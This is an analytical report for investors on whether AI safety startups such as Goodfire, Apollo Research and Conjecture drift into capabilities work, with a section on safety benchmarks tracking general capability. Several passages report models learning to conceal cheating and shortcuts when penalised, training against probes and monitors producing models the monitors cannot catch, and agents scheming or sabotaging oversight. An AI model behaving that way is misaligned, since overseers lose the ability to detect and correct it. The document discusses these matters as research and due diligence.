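In February 2026, Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. Goodfire also said it was starting to put more energy into training models.

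McGrath explained the plan the same day in Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants to see what a model is learning from each example during training and choose which parts it keeps. In his demonstration, a model trained on maths answers written in pirate speech learns both the maths and the pirate speech. Interpretability tools can break the change in the model into labelled parts, so an engineer might keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. Blocking the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but McGrath says other algorithms work.

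Many people in AI safety were alarmed. Their worry is about probes, which are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of some behaviour, such as lying. If developers reward a model for not triggering the probe, it may learn to lie in a way the probe can't detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

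One critic said there was now a lab whose whole value lay in using interpretability to measure misalignment and training against the results. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder for everyone. Some labs hope to use interpretability as a final check on a trained model, with tools that played no part in the training, and that check is much less useful if the model has been trained against those tools.

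There is evidence for the general worry. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview with McGrath and Balsam, the host of The Cognitive Revolution brought up an earlier OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it was cheating. The model learned to hide the cheating rather than stop. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a similar result after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

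However, both penalties applied to written reasoning, and McGrath explained in the same interview that Goodfire's method works differently. Goodfire attached its probe to a frozen copy of the model. The copy processed text from the model in training, and the probe's reading of the copy's internals became the reward. The model in training couldn't change the copy, so it could increase its reward only by writing different text. McGrath agreed that the cruder method of adjusting the model directly through the probe fails almost immediately.

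Goodfire reports that this roughly halved hallucinations (confident false statements). The method kept working over billions of tokens (word fragments) of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. When the researchers pushed training too far, the model became incoherent before it learned to hallucinate in ways the probe missed. They also checked the trained model's claims with another AI model that could search the web, so they weren't relying on the probe alone.

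That is good evidence about hallucinations but much weaker evidence about deception, because a web search can't reveal whether a model is hiding its aims. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using these methods today to make a model less deceptive, and that there might be uses nobody should ever attempt. FAR AI, a safety research group, explored similar set-ups at about the same time and found that some of them taught models to hide.

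In the longer term, McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, while a test before release can be slower and use more, so developers might end up using different tools for each anyway. He concedes in a footnote that the tools share some assumptions about how models work, which limits how independent the test can be. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should use the method in a frontier training run yet. He would first want exercises showing that auditors could still find a model's problems at least as well as before.

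Goodfire has not published everything it knows about the method. McGrath said this was partly for commercial reasons and partly so that the company could pull back if some of the work proved dangerous. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. Withholding the details also makes the safety claims harder to check.

### Goodfire's customers and its critics

Critics also disputed how much Goodfire's profits depend on training on interpretability. McGrath agreed with a commenter who said it was only one of the company's directions and not crucial to its profits. A critic answered that people who had worked with Goodfire, or knew it well, had said it was central to the sales pitch. Balsam's account partly supports McGrath. He said deals start in the seven figures, with customers in life sciences, finance, government and other businesses, and that much of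 the work of adapting customers' models still uses ordinary training methods. But he also said the company wants to move that work towards intentional design over time.

A critic asked McGrath whether frontier labs would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought it highly unlikely, because the few possible buyers would each want exclusivity and could easily copy the technique and then do without Goodfire. He wouldn't rule them out, since Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools or, one day, a training method that had passed strict tests. The critic wasn't fully reassured and expected the usual path to be a partnership followed by an acquisition.

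In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. The same month, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own.

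Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI was getting help with interpretability but thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns. None of this breaks McGrath's promise, because monitoring a training run is different from using a probe to shape one. But an investor who relied on his forecast about customers would have been wrong within nine months. Refusing a $5 billion offer is better evidence of independence than anything he wrote in February, though a founder who expected a higher price later might also have refused.

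A critic also wrote that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising the company, and that some of these were secret. McGrath answered "Fair" and said that the default paperwork no longer contained them. He wouldn't discuss the details, and accepted that this was a reason to trust him less. Goodfire has confirmed that such clauses were once standard, but not how many people signed them, whether any were secret or whether former employees are now free to speak. This matters to investors because reference calls with former staff are one of the few ways to learn how a founder behaves under pressure.

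Whether Goodfire has moved away from safety work depends on what its early backers thought they were funding. In the 2024 seed announcement, Ho promised to make models "more interpretable and editable", and in a July 2025 essay Goodfire's chief executive named "intentionally designed systems" as the goal. Someone who had read these closely would not have been very surprised by the company's direction in 2026. But McGrath also expects the method to let models learn more from each example, which would make AI more capable whether or not it made it safer. Goodfire still does interpretability, but it now has a stronger commercial reason to use it for building models, and its critics are right that this makes the consequences of being wrong more serious.

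### Conjecture and founder control

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, a London alignment company, in 2022. They said they wanted to train and study the most advanced models without pushing the capabilities frontier. They had unusually firm control of the company, with a supermajority of the voting shares and every important board seat, and they told investors they meant to keep both indefinitely, even if the company went public.

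In 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a transcription tool. It also moved its research towards "cognitive emulation", which means building AI systems that reason in limited, human-like steps that people can follow. Transcription does little to reduce catastrophic risk, but selling it can pay for research without making frontier models stronger. On that reading, Verbalize was a side business. It still took engineers' time, and its customers have no reason to care whether the alignment research succeeds.

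In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous group writing as Omega argued, among other things, that the company did weak research and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. But Leahy became one of the best-known campaigners for stopping the race to build superhuman AI, so it is hard to argue that money had softened his views.

Conjecture is hard to classify when counting startups that moved away from safety work. Its founders kept voting control and continued to express the same fears, while its research agenda and products changed. Voting control prevented investors from forcing a change of direction, but it could not make the company's transcription work relevant to safety. It also meant that no outside shareholder could stop the founders if they chose badly.

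### Mechanize was never a safety startup

Mechanize is often discussed alongside startups that moved away from safety, but its aim from the start was to enable the full automation of work. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched it in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise tasks, which is capabilities work by any ordinary definition.

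The launch angered people who had treated Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safer. Some felt that money given to understand AI progress had in effect trained the founders of a company meant to speed it up. The founders argued that automation would make people enormously richer, and noted that the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages.

Mechanize's founders had not hidden their views. Barnett had argued in public against a long pause in AI development in 2023, well before the company existed. An investor who read his essays would have known more about his views than one who only noticed where he worked. Counting Mechanize as a safety startup that abandoned safety would therefore overstate how often such startups do so. The case does show that a grant for safety-relevant research can build skills and reputations that people later use for something else.

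### Companies that kept to safety work or sold

Apollo Research is the clearest counterexample to the claim that smaller safety startups "almost inevitably" move away from safety work. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation focused on deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. It also had a small governance team and an interpretability team. Several members of the interpretability team moved to Goodfire in 2025.

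Apollo Research's work has changed a lot since then but has stayed close to the original problem. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company's main priority is now the "science of scheming", the study of whether and how future models will come to deceive their developers. Evaluations of current models come second because they can't show what the next generation will do. The company also sells monitoring tools. When it became a public benefit corporation, it said that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and intended to help shape it.

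Some of Apollo Research's rules cost it money. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks for payment at market rates but refuses investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it turns down work if the pay depends on the result. Goodfire took money from Anthropic, which would be a serious problem for an auditor but is less of one for a toolmaker.

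The pilot at OpenAI is a harder test, with a team of six from Apollo spending four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as an essential condition. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

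Apollo has already used its right to describe the limits. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion. A company that cared only about the next contract would probably not have said this about a powerful partner in the middle of a project. Apollo still went ahead on the narrower terms, and the wording of its final reports will reveal more about its priorities.

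Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on how to make language models ignore their safety training. It still sells red-teaming and protection against such attacks, so its work has stayed close to that research. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Investors should ask about this link to a frontier lab, but it isn't evidence that the company's work has changed.

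Haize Labs also began with automated red-teaming, and once worked with Goodfire on using interpretability to find weaknesses in models. In 2025 it released Verdict, an open-source library for building automated judges that grade other models' answers. A customer can use such a judge to catch dangerous output or to make a sales chatbot more polite. These judges could be a natural extension of the company's safety work or the start of a move into general quality control, depending on who buys them and what for.

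OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a security-testing company, in March 2026. Promptfoo may continue much the same testing inside OpenAI, but outsiders will find it hard to tell if that changes. It had also always sold to ordinary software developers, so a strict count of companies founded to reduce catastrophic risk might exclude it.

### One founder's account of drift

Most of these stories come from announcements and critics. One founder described their own startup's move away from safety work in a public discussion, without naming the company.

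A new company needs a board whose members share its values and an incentive scheme that rewards the right work. Neither is urgent, so founders who are short of time put them off and start on a prototype. The missing board hardly matters if the prototype fails, but if it succeeds, customers arrive and the founders have even less time to go back and set up the board and incentives. The company then hires people to serve those customers. The new staff respond to the incentives they find, the culture shifts, and the work leans towards capabilities until nobody is sure whether it is a safety company or a capabilities company.

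In this version, founders can move away from safety work without lying or even talking themselves into it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo worried that founders would rationalise one decision after another, but here they never get round to making the important decision. An investor who asks only about values would hear sincere answers throughout.

The founder advises finding a good board early and getting a written commitment to public benefit status or something stronger. If a co-founder were evasive about this, the founder would look for a different co-founder. Apollo did roughly this when it announced its new legal form, governance rules and separate product team together. Goodfire was a public benefit corporation more than a year before the argument over training, so the legal form alone didn't prevent it.

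This is one person's memory of one company, and nobody else from the company has given their side. The founder also thinks that startup founders tend to be power-hungry and doubts whether venture capital suits safety work at all, which may affect how they tell the story. The account is still useful because an investor can see evidence of every step, such as an empty board seat or a job advertisement.

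### What rate of drift the cases support

| Company | Original aim | Later work | What changed | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Understand and edit AI models | Interpretability for science, monitoring and training | More effort on shaping models in training | Critics say it may ruin the tools; McGrath says careful methods can avoid this |
| Conjecture | Alignment research without pushing the frontier | Cognitive emulation; a transcription tool | New agenda and a product unrelated to catastrophic risk | Omega doubted the research and the business plan |
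| Apollo Research | Evaluate models for deception | Science of scheming, evaluations, monitoring tools | Became a company and added products | Little dispute about its aims; some doubt that monitors reduce risk |
| Gray Swan | Find and fix weaknesses in models | Red-teaming and protection | Little | No prominent dispute |
| Haize Labs | Automated red-teaming | Red-teaming and automated judges | Broader quality testing | No prominent dispute |
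| Promptfoo | Test AI applications for developers | Security testing for OpenAI | OpenAI bought it | Unclear whether it was ever a safety company in the strict sense |
| Mechanize | Automate all work | Simulated workplaces for training AI | Nothing, though its founders left a research group | Critics felt betrayed; founders had stated their views |

Of the six companies other than Mechanize, none has clearly abandoned safety work. A looser definition of moving away might include any company that took on substantial work outside safety or was acquired by a frontier lab. Goodfire, Conjecture and Promptfoo would then qualify, making three of the six.

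Six companies are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 46%, and a count of three with anything from 12% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The estimate depends about as much on how "moving away" is defined as on the data.

The sample also isn't random. It consists of companies that raised a lot of money, published research or drew criticism. BlueDot says that at least four startups have come out of its AI strategy course alone, and the sample includes none of them. If there are thirty safety startups in all and nothing is known about twenty-four of them, then with three known cases of drift, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

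It is hard to guess whether the missing companies make the figure too high or too low. A startup that refuses to leave safety work may run out of money and close, so counting only the survivors would make drift look more common than it is. But a small company that moves into ordinary business software causes no scandal and nobody writes a critique of it, which makes drift look rarer. Mawby and Landes argue that startups at least fail visibly. That is true of bankruptcy, but a company that drifts may have rising sales and look successful from the outside.

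Another problem is that these startups are young. Goodfire began in 2024 and Apollo in 2023, and neither has yet gone through the later funding rounds in which founders commonly lose control of the board. If a startup is still doing safety work after three years, its founders may not yet have had an offer that would tempt them to stop.

How much the rate of drift matters to a funder depends on how much harm drifted companies do. If a drifted company does as much harm as a company that stays on course does good, backing such companies is worthwhile on average as long as fewer than half of them drift. If it does four times as much harm, the limit falls to a fifth. The known cases don't show whether the actual rate is below either limit. The critic therefore has no basis for saying "almost inevitably", and Mawby and Landes are right that no pattern has been established. But too little evidence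 of a pattern is a poor reason for confidence, particularly for an investor whose money would be hard to get back.

Someone could answer this question much better with a modest amount of work. They would list every safety startup that a few accelerators and funds backed in a given year, including the ones that closed, and record what each startup said it would do. They would then check once a year what each startup sold, to whom, and how many of its staff still worked on the original problem.

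### What microfinance measured

Researchers have studied a similar question in microfinance, which means making very small loans to poor people. Many lenders began as charities and later took commercial money. Critics feared these lenders would drift towards better-off customers, since one large loan costs less to manage than ten small ones.

The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican microfinance lender that started as a nonprofit and listed on the stock market in 2007. Its existing shareholders made a fortune, while its borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, the microfinance pioneer who founded Grameen Bank, denounced it. Anyone judging microfinance by Compartamos would have concluded that commercial money ruins the mission.

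Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, looked at lenders in many countries over eleven years. They used average loan size as their main measure of whether lenders had drifted away from poor customers, reasoning that poorer people borrow less. They found that across the industry, average loans had not grown, and lenders had not shifted towards city customers or away from group loans. But lenders whose average profits or costs rose tended to make larger loans, so there was some pressure to drift.

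Loan size, which Mersland and Strøm used, is an imperfect measure of mission drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) point out in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* that a lender may give bigger loans to the same poor customers as they prove reliable, or lend to richer people to subsidise poorer ones. Conjecture's transcription tool is similarly hard to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a product funds the mission or replaces it. Mersland and Strøm also relied on lenders that had gone through an outside rating, which the weakest lenders probably avoided.

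The numerical result can't be applied to AI companies. Microlenders sell roughly the same thing before and after they drift, while an AI company can turn a safety tool into a capabilities tool with a few months' work. Village lenders also never received offers as large as $5 billion. But a famous case can still differ from the average in AI, as it did in microlending, where nobody could see the difference until researchers agreed on something to measure. AI safety has no equivalent of average loan size yet. The nearest candidate is the share of a company's staff doing safety work, but people would have to agree on which work counts.

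## How can an investor tell safety work from capabilities work sold as safety?

Stopping a coding agent from deleting customers' databases makes it both safer and easier to sell. A founder may sincerely call this safety work, but an investor has to look at what the product does, who buys it and why.

### Questions about a theory of change

A theory of change can sound convincing as a whole and still contain a step that nobody has thought through. Five questions help an investor find that step:

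1. Which harm becomes less likely? "Unsafe AI" is too vague to argue about, while "an AI agent secretly sabotages the tests meant to catch it" is specific enough.
2. By what steps does the product make that harm less likely, and which step has the least evidence?
3. Who pays? A lab's safety team, its training team and a bank's security department all want different things.
4. Do they pay for the safety part, or would they buy the product just as happily without it?
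5. What will the best-paying customer want next?

An investor could try these on a real plan, Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026). Apollo starts by monitoring single coding agents. It then wants to secure teams of agents, and eventually whole companies made up of agents, which may need something like human courts and voting systems. The harm is fairly clear, since Apollo is worried about agents that deceive or sabotage the organisations running them. The move from one agent to many has the least evidence behind it. Apollo expects new failures there. For example, agents might disagree about strategy and one might decide to sabotage the project. Experience with single agents may not help much with such failures.

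Customers may also buy a safety product for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Apollo Research offers security teams an audit trail and a tool that blocks risky actions, such as a change to a live system that nobody asked for. A security team would want these even if it had no concern about scheming AI. Apollo says in a 2026 job announcement, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, that its monitor also looks for deception and attempts to undermine oversight. An investor could ask how many customers have those alerts switched on and what happens when one goes off. If almost nobody reads them, customers are paying for ordinary security, and the safety features depend on Apollo's willingness to keep building them without customer demand.

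### Which startups do more good than harm

In 2025, soon after Mechanize launched, a founder at Coordinal Research asked other people in AI safety which startups were "net positive", meaning they do more good than harm. Coordinal works on automating safety research. In the discussion, *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, the founder described getting contradictory advice. Some people thought a company selling evaluations was doing the labs' work for them. Others dismissed work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) because they thought the problem would soon go away, or said automated research was just capabilities work. Sometimes the same person gave the opposite opinion a month later.

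Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks almost all startups are good because they solve problems for people, including the AI art company Midjourney and the AI music company Suno. In his view, the harmful ones are a small group that bet on building very powerful AGI or on speeding up AI research. But he thinks people worried about AI are unusually likely to start those companies, because they expect such technologies before most investors do, which gives them an edge in making money from them. This makes screening founders harder, because a founder who takes AGI seriously enough to fear it also knows where the largest profits might be.

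Habryka also said that avoiding harm is very different from substantially improving safety. His optimism about ordinary startups is therefore little help to a mission-focused investor. A good music company, for example, may be harmless, but it doesn't need money set aside for reducing AI risk.

A much gloomier commenter wrote that every company started by safety-conscious people had so far done more harm than good, and that the median idea somebody believes is helpful does too. The commenter later called this too general and instead claimed that every general-purpose frontier company had been harmful, while narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably good. The revised claim is quite close to Habryka's view. It also leaves little support for the claim about the median idea, since most ideas for safety startups don't involve training a frontier model.

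Another participant sorted companies by field. They rated companies working on interpretability, alignment, evaluations and security as positive, including Goodfire, Gray Swan and Conjecture. They considered Anthropic debatable, along with companies that apply AI to one problem, such as the coding tool Cursor. They rated companies as negative if they aim to build AGI without a serious commitment to safety, or worsen the race without any compensating benefit.

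This is a reasonable first sort, because customers for evaluations and security sometimes pay to hear about faults. But a company can stay in its field while its work changes, as Goodfire did when it put more effort into training models. An evaluation can also show a lab's engineers which skill to improve next. One commenter called interpretability a "no brainer", provided that it improves understanding and doesn't just seem to.

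Someone has suggested that an ideal safety startup would be worth billions if and only if AI safety were solved. No real company comes close, but investors can use the idea by asking a founder to describe a future in which the company succeeds financially and AI is no safer. Any honest founder can do this, and investors can learn from how little would have to go wrong for that future to happen.

### What a safety score measures

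Founders often support their claims with a benchmark, a standard test that lets people compare models. In their 2024 paper on safetywashing, Ren and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. They used twelve, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models.
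2. Rescale each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Combine the benchmarks into one capabilities score. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
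4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by the safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 100% if the order is the same, -100% if it is reversed and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues first reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. They called any correlation under 40% low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, American students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two similar tests, correlate at 81.5%.

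| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
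| Human jailbreaks | Resists attacks written by people | -31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | -87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, though the result could depend on the scoring method. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers, but a company could report either of two different measures as "calibration". The Brier score, a common one, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% in language models because its formula rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The other measure leaves out the reward for accuracy and correlated with it at only 20.1%.

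Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people accept work as safety research because a famous safety team did it. They write that some of this work is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. They add that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when writing for grantmakers. A founder pitching to a safety fund has the same reason.

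### An example with five models

Suppose five models, A to E, take two capability tests and two safety tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | -1.74 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 25 | -0.87 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | -0.55 | 40 | 35 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 1.05 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 65 | 2.10 | 75 | 50 |

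Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on knowledge and 1.04 below on maths. Principal component analysis gives equal weight to two tests whose scores rise together, so A's capabilities score is the sum of those two numbers divided by the square root of 2, or -1.74.

Spearman's correlation is 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, S is 26 and the correlation is -30%.

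A startup that sells a method for making models truthful might show an investor that its customer's truthfulness score rose from 40 to 60 in a year. If the customer also replaced model C with model D that year, and model D scores 60 without the product, the whole improvement came from the new model. The investor needs to compare model D's scores with and without the product. If model D scores 68 with it, the startup has added eight points, regardless of the 90% correlation.

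A high correlation suggests that the next model will probably do better on the test anyway, so the startup would be competing with its customers' own model upgrades. It doesn't prove that the product is useless or that truthfulness doesn't matter. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. The problems that showed negative correlations in their results are more promising for a safety startup, since they got worse as models improved.

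A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a test is good either. A test that gave every model a random score would measure nothing, yet its correlation with capability would be about zero.

Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule about comparing results on the same model would do much good in research, because researchers tend to ignore such rules in later papers once a benchmark becomes popular. An investor has more power here than a journal and can ask for the comparison before investing.

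### What researchers have found since

The 2024 percentages come from models that are now obsolete, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and most of the tests involved answering questions. Many safety startups now sell tools for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models working as agents choose harmful tools. Its safety scores barely correlated with users' ratings of the models' general quality (about 0.10, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Ren and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2024, when tests of how models tend to behave tracked capability less closely than a test of moral knowledge did, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring it each time.

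Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

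Anyone selling a monitor for AI misbehaviour can raise its detection rate by making it flag more activity. A monitor that flags everything catches 100% of misbehaviour, so an investor who is shown a high detection rate should also ask about false alarms.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can get a good safety score because it lacks the ability to finish the task. A startup that tested only on AgentHarm could improve the safety score of a customer's model by making the model less capable.

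Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find a trade-off between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of -0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Many pitch decks compare four or five models, which is weak evidence for any general claim about safety and capability.

### Can the same product be useful and profitable?

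Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, believes that some products can reduce extreme risks and make money. He published his argument, *The case for AGI safety products*, alongside the announcement that Apollo was becoming a company, so he was also defending a decision he had just made. He thinks such a product must be safe and profitable, and that improving it for customers must also improve safety at the frontier.

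This depends on what Hobbhahn calls transfer. Future systems have to resemble today's enough for lessons to carry over, and some dangers have to share a solution with problems ordinary businesses already have. Few companies ask whether their AI is scheming, but many want to be sure it won't leak private data. Hobbhahn thinks a well-calibrated monitor for one could be adapted to the other. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also restrict a misaligned model. He accepts that anyone who thinks safety mainly depends on a theoretical breakthrough should reject his argument.

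If such products are profitable, companies with no interest in safety might build them anyway. Hobbhahn replies that someone usually has to create the market first, that few people understand the problem, and that a company which only follows demand will react after the damage is done. His last point is strong for a catastrophe that comes without warning, but weaker for everyday agent failures, which customers notice and complain about.

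In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet confirmed in practice that monitoring would find a broad market. Later that year, Apollo described its monitor in a job announcement as "deployed across many organizations", but gave no revenue or customer numbers. Apollo also tested the system that Anthropic uses to decide whether to allow a coding agent's next action. This modestly supports transfer, because Apollo used similar expertise for its own customers and for a frontier lab. Nobody knows yet whether this expertise will carry over to systems clever enough to hide from a monitor.

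The commenter who feared that monitors would just make AI more reliable for commerce added that this would make training new models more profitable and a collapse in AI investment less likely. Apollo's side answered that labs already have hundreds of people working full time on better models, so a monitor would hardly advance the frontier, and that it does little harm if other companies write code faster. This deals well with the concern that monitors improve the models themselves. It doesn't fully answer the point about profits and investment, though one startup's effect on the industry's finances must be tiny.

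Hobbhahn's own list of risks is more troubling. A company that sells safety evaluations may find that labs pay more for capability evaluations, or for training environments such as the simulated workplaces that Mechanize builds. A company with a safety monitor may find that customers would rather use it to analyse performance. If the labs are too small a market, a company may start making products for other businesses that have no connection to advanced AI.

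A founder can make an argument for taking each step. Selling training environments could help the company grow and increase its safety budget. Monitoring ordinary failures could teach its engineers to build better monitors of every kind. Hobbhahn thinks both arguments are sometimes true, and that it is really hard to tell when. His case for safety products therefore relies on a judgement that, by his own account, founders are badly placed to make. It may still be right, but somebody other than the founder should check it. An investor could ask the founder to write down in advance what would show that a sideline wasn't helping. For example, the company might agree to drop any sideline that brings in a fifth of revenue for a year without paying for any extra safety researchers.

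One reader of the essay thought founders should worry less about this, because successful startups usually change direction at least once. The reader advised building whatever sells and returning to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. That might work for a founder with a very firm plan, but by then most of the staff and customers will have come for the first product, and the later investors may have too.

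### A monitoring company gets a better offer

Larkfield is a hypothetical company with twelve employees. It sells software that monitors coding agents and stops them when they do something they shouldn't. Its fifteen customers, mostly banks and software firms, each pay $80,000 a year, for a total of $1.2 million. Larkfield has collected many cases in which agents failed at realistic work.

A frontier lab offers $3 million a year for training environments based on those cases. The founder wants to accept. The contract would need eight new engineers and cost $2 million to deliver, leaving $1 million to hire four safety researchers. She also argues that models trained on these failures will fail less often, which is what Larkfield wanted from the start.

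The monitor prevents a clear harm, because it stops agents from damaging systems or concealing what they have done. The founder can say only that the environments will make agents more reliable. Some of the failures in the collection involve deception, but most are ordinary incompetence, such as an agent misreading a specification, and training a model on those makes it a better programmer.

The lab wants to use Larkfield's own monitor to score the model during training, subtracting points whenever the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI and Google have both seen models hide behaviour that was penalised in a similar way. The lab might end up with a model that Larkfield's monitor can't catch, and the banks would then be paying for a monitor that no longer works on the newest agents.

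To find out whether the lab is paying for safety, the founder could offer it a smaller package of only the deception cases, for testing finished models and not for training. If the lab says this would be worth $300,000, a tenth of the full price, then the rest was for making the model more capable. It also helps to know which team's budget the money comes from, since a safety team and a training team will ask for very different things when the contract is up for renewal.

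The lab will probably ask next for harder tasks, more of them, and perhaps a promise not to supply its competitors. Larkfield would find this hard to refuse, because the lab would already provide 71% of its revenue. Eight of the twelve new people would be doing capabilities work.

The founder's best reply is that other companies already sell training environments, so the lab will get them anyway and Larkfield might as well have the four researchers. She is probably right that one more supplier makes little difference to the lab. But other companies also sell monitors, so if she discounts the harm Larkfield does because somebody else would do it, she has to discount the good it does too.

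The $300,000 package looks like the better deal for a mission-focused investor, even though it pays for one or two researchers instead of four. But once the lab has the test cases, Larkfield can't easily check that nobody trains a model on them. It could keep the cases on its own computers and run the tests itself, though that would cost more and might lose the sale.

### What a false claim can cost

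Lying to investors about a product can be securities fraud, even in a small private company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments in the United States, has brought several cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. In March 2024 it announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had advertised AI that they weren't using as described (SEC, 2024). A few months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud charges against the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that had already closed (Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*).

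Individuals can face prison as well as fines. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, includes the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company accused of inventing results for its AI product. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The survey's main subject is Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for a shopping app called Nate. He allegedly told investors that its AI completed over 90% of purchases unaided, when call-centre workers were placing the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his was the first such case heading for trial, so the courts have not yet ruled on how far the law reaches.

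The SEC can charge a founder who didn't mean to deceive anyone. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), a startup raised over $5.3 million from more than 4,000 people using revenue forecasts that had no reasonable basis and a customer waiting list that didn't exist. The SEC alleged negligence. The founder settled without admitting the allegations and agreed, subject to a court's approval, to pay about $109,000 including interest. That is a weak deterrent, at roughly 2% of what the company raised.

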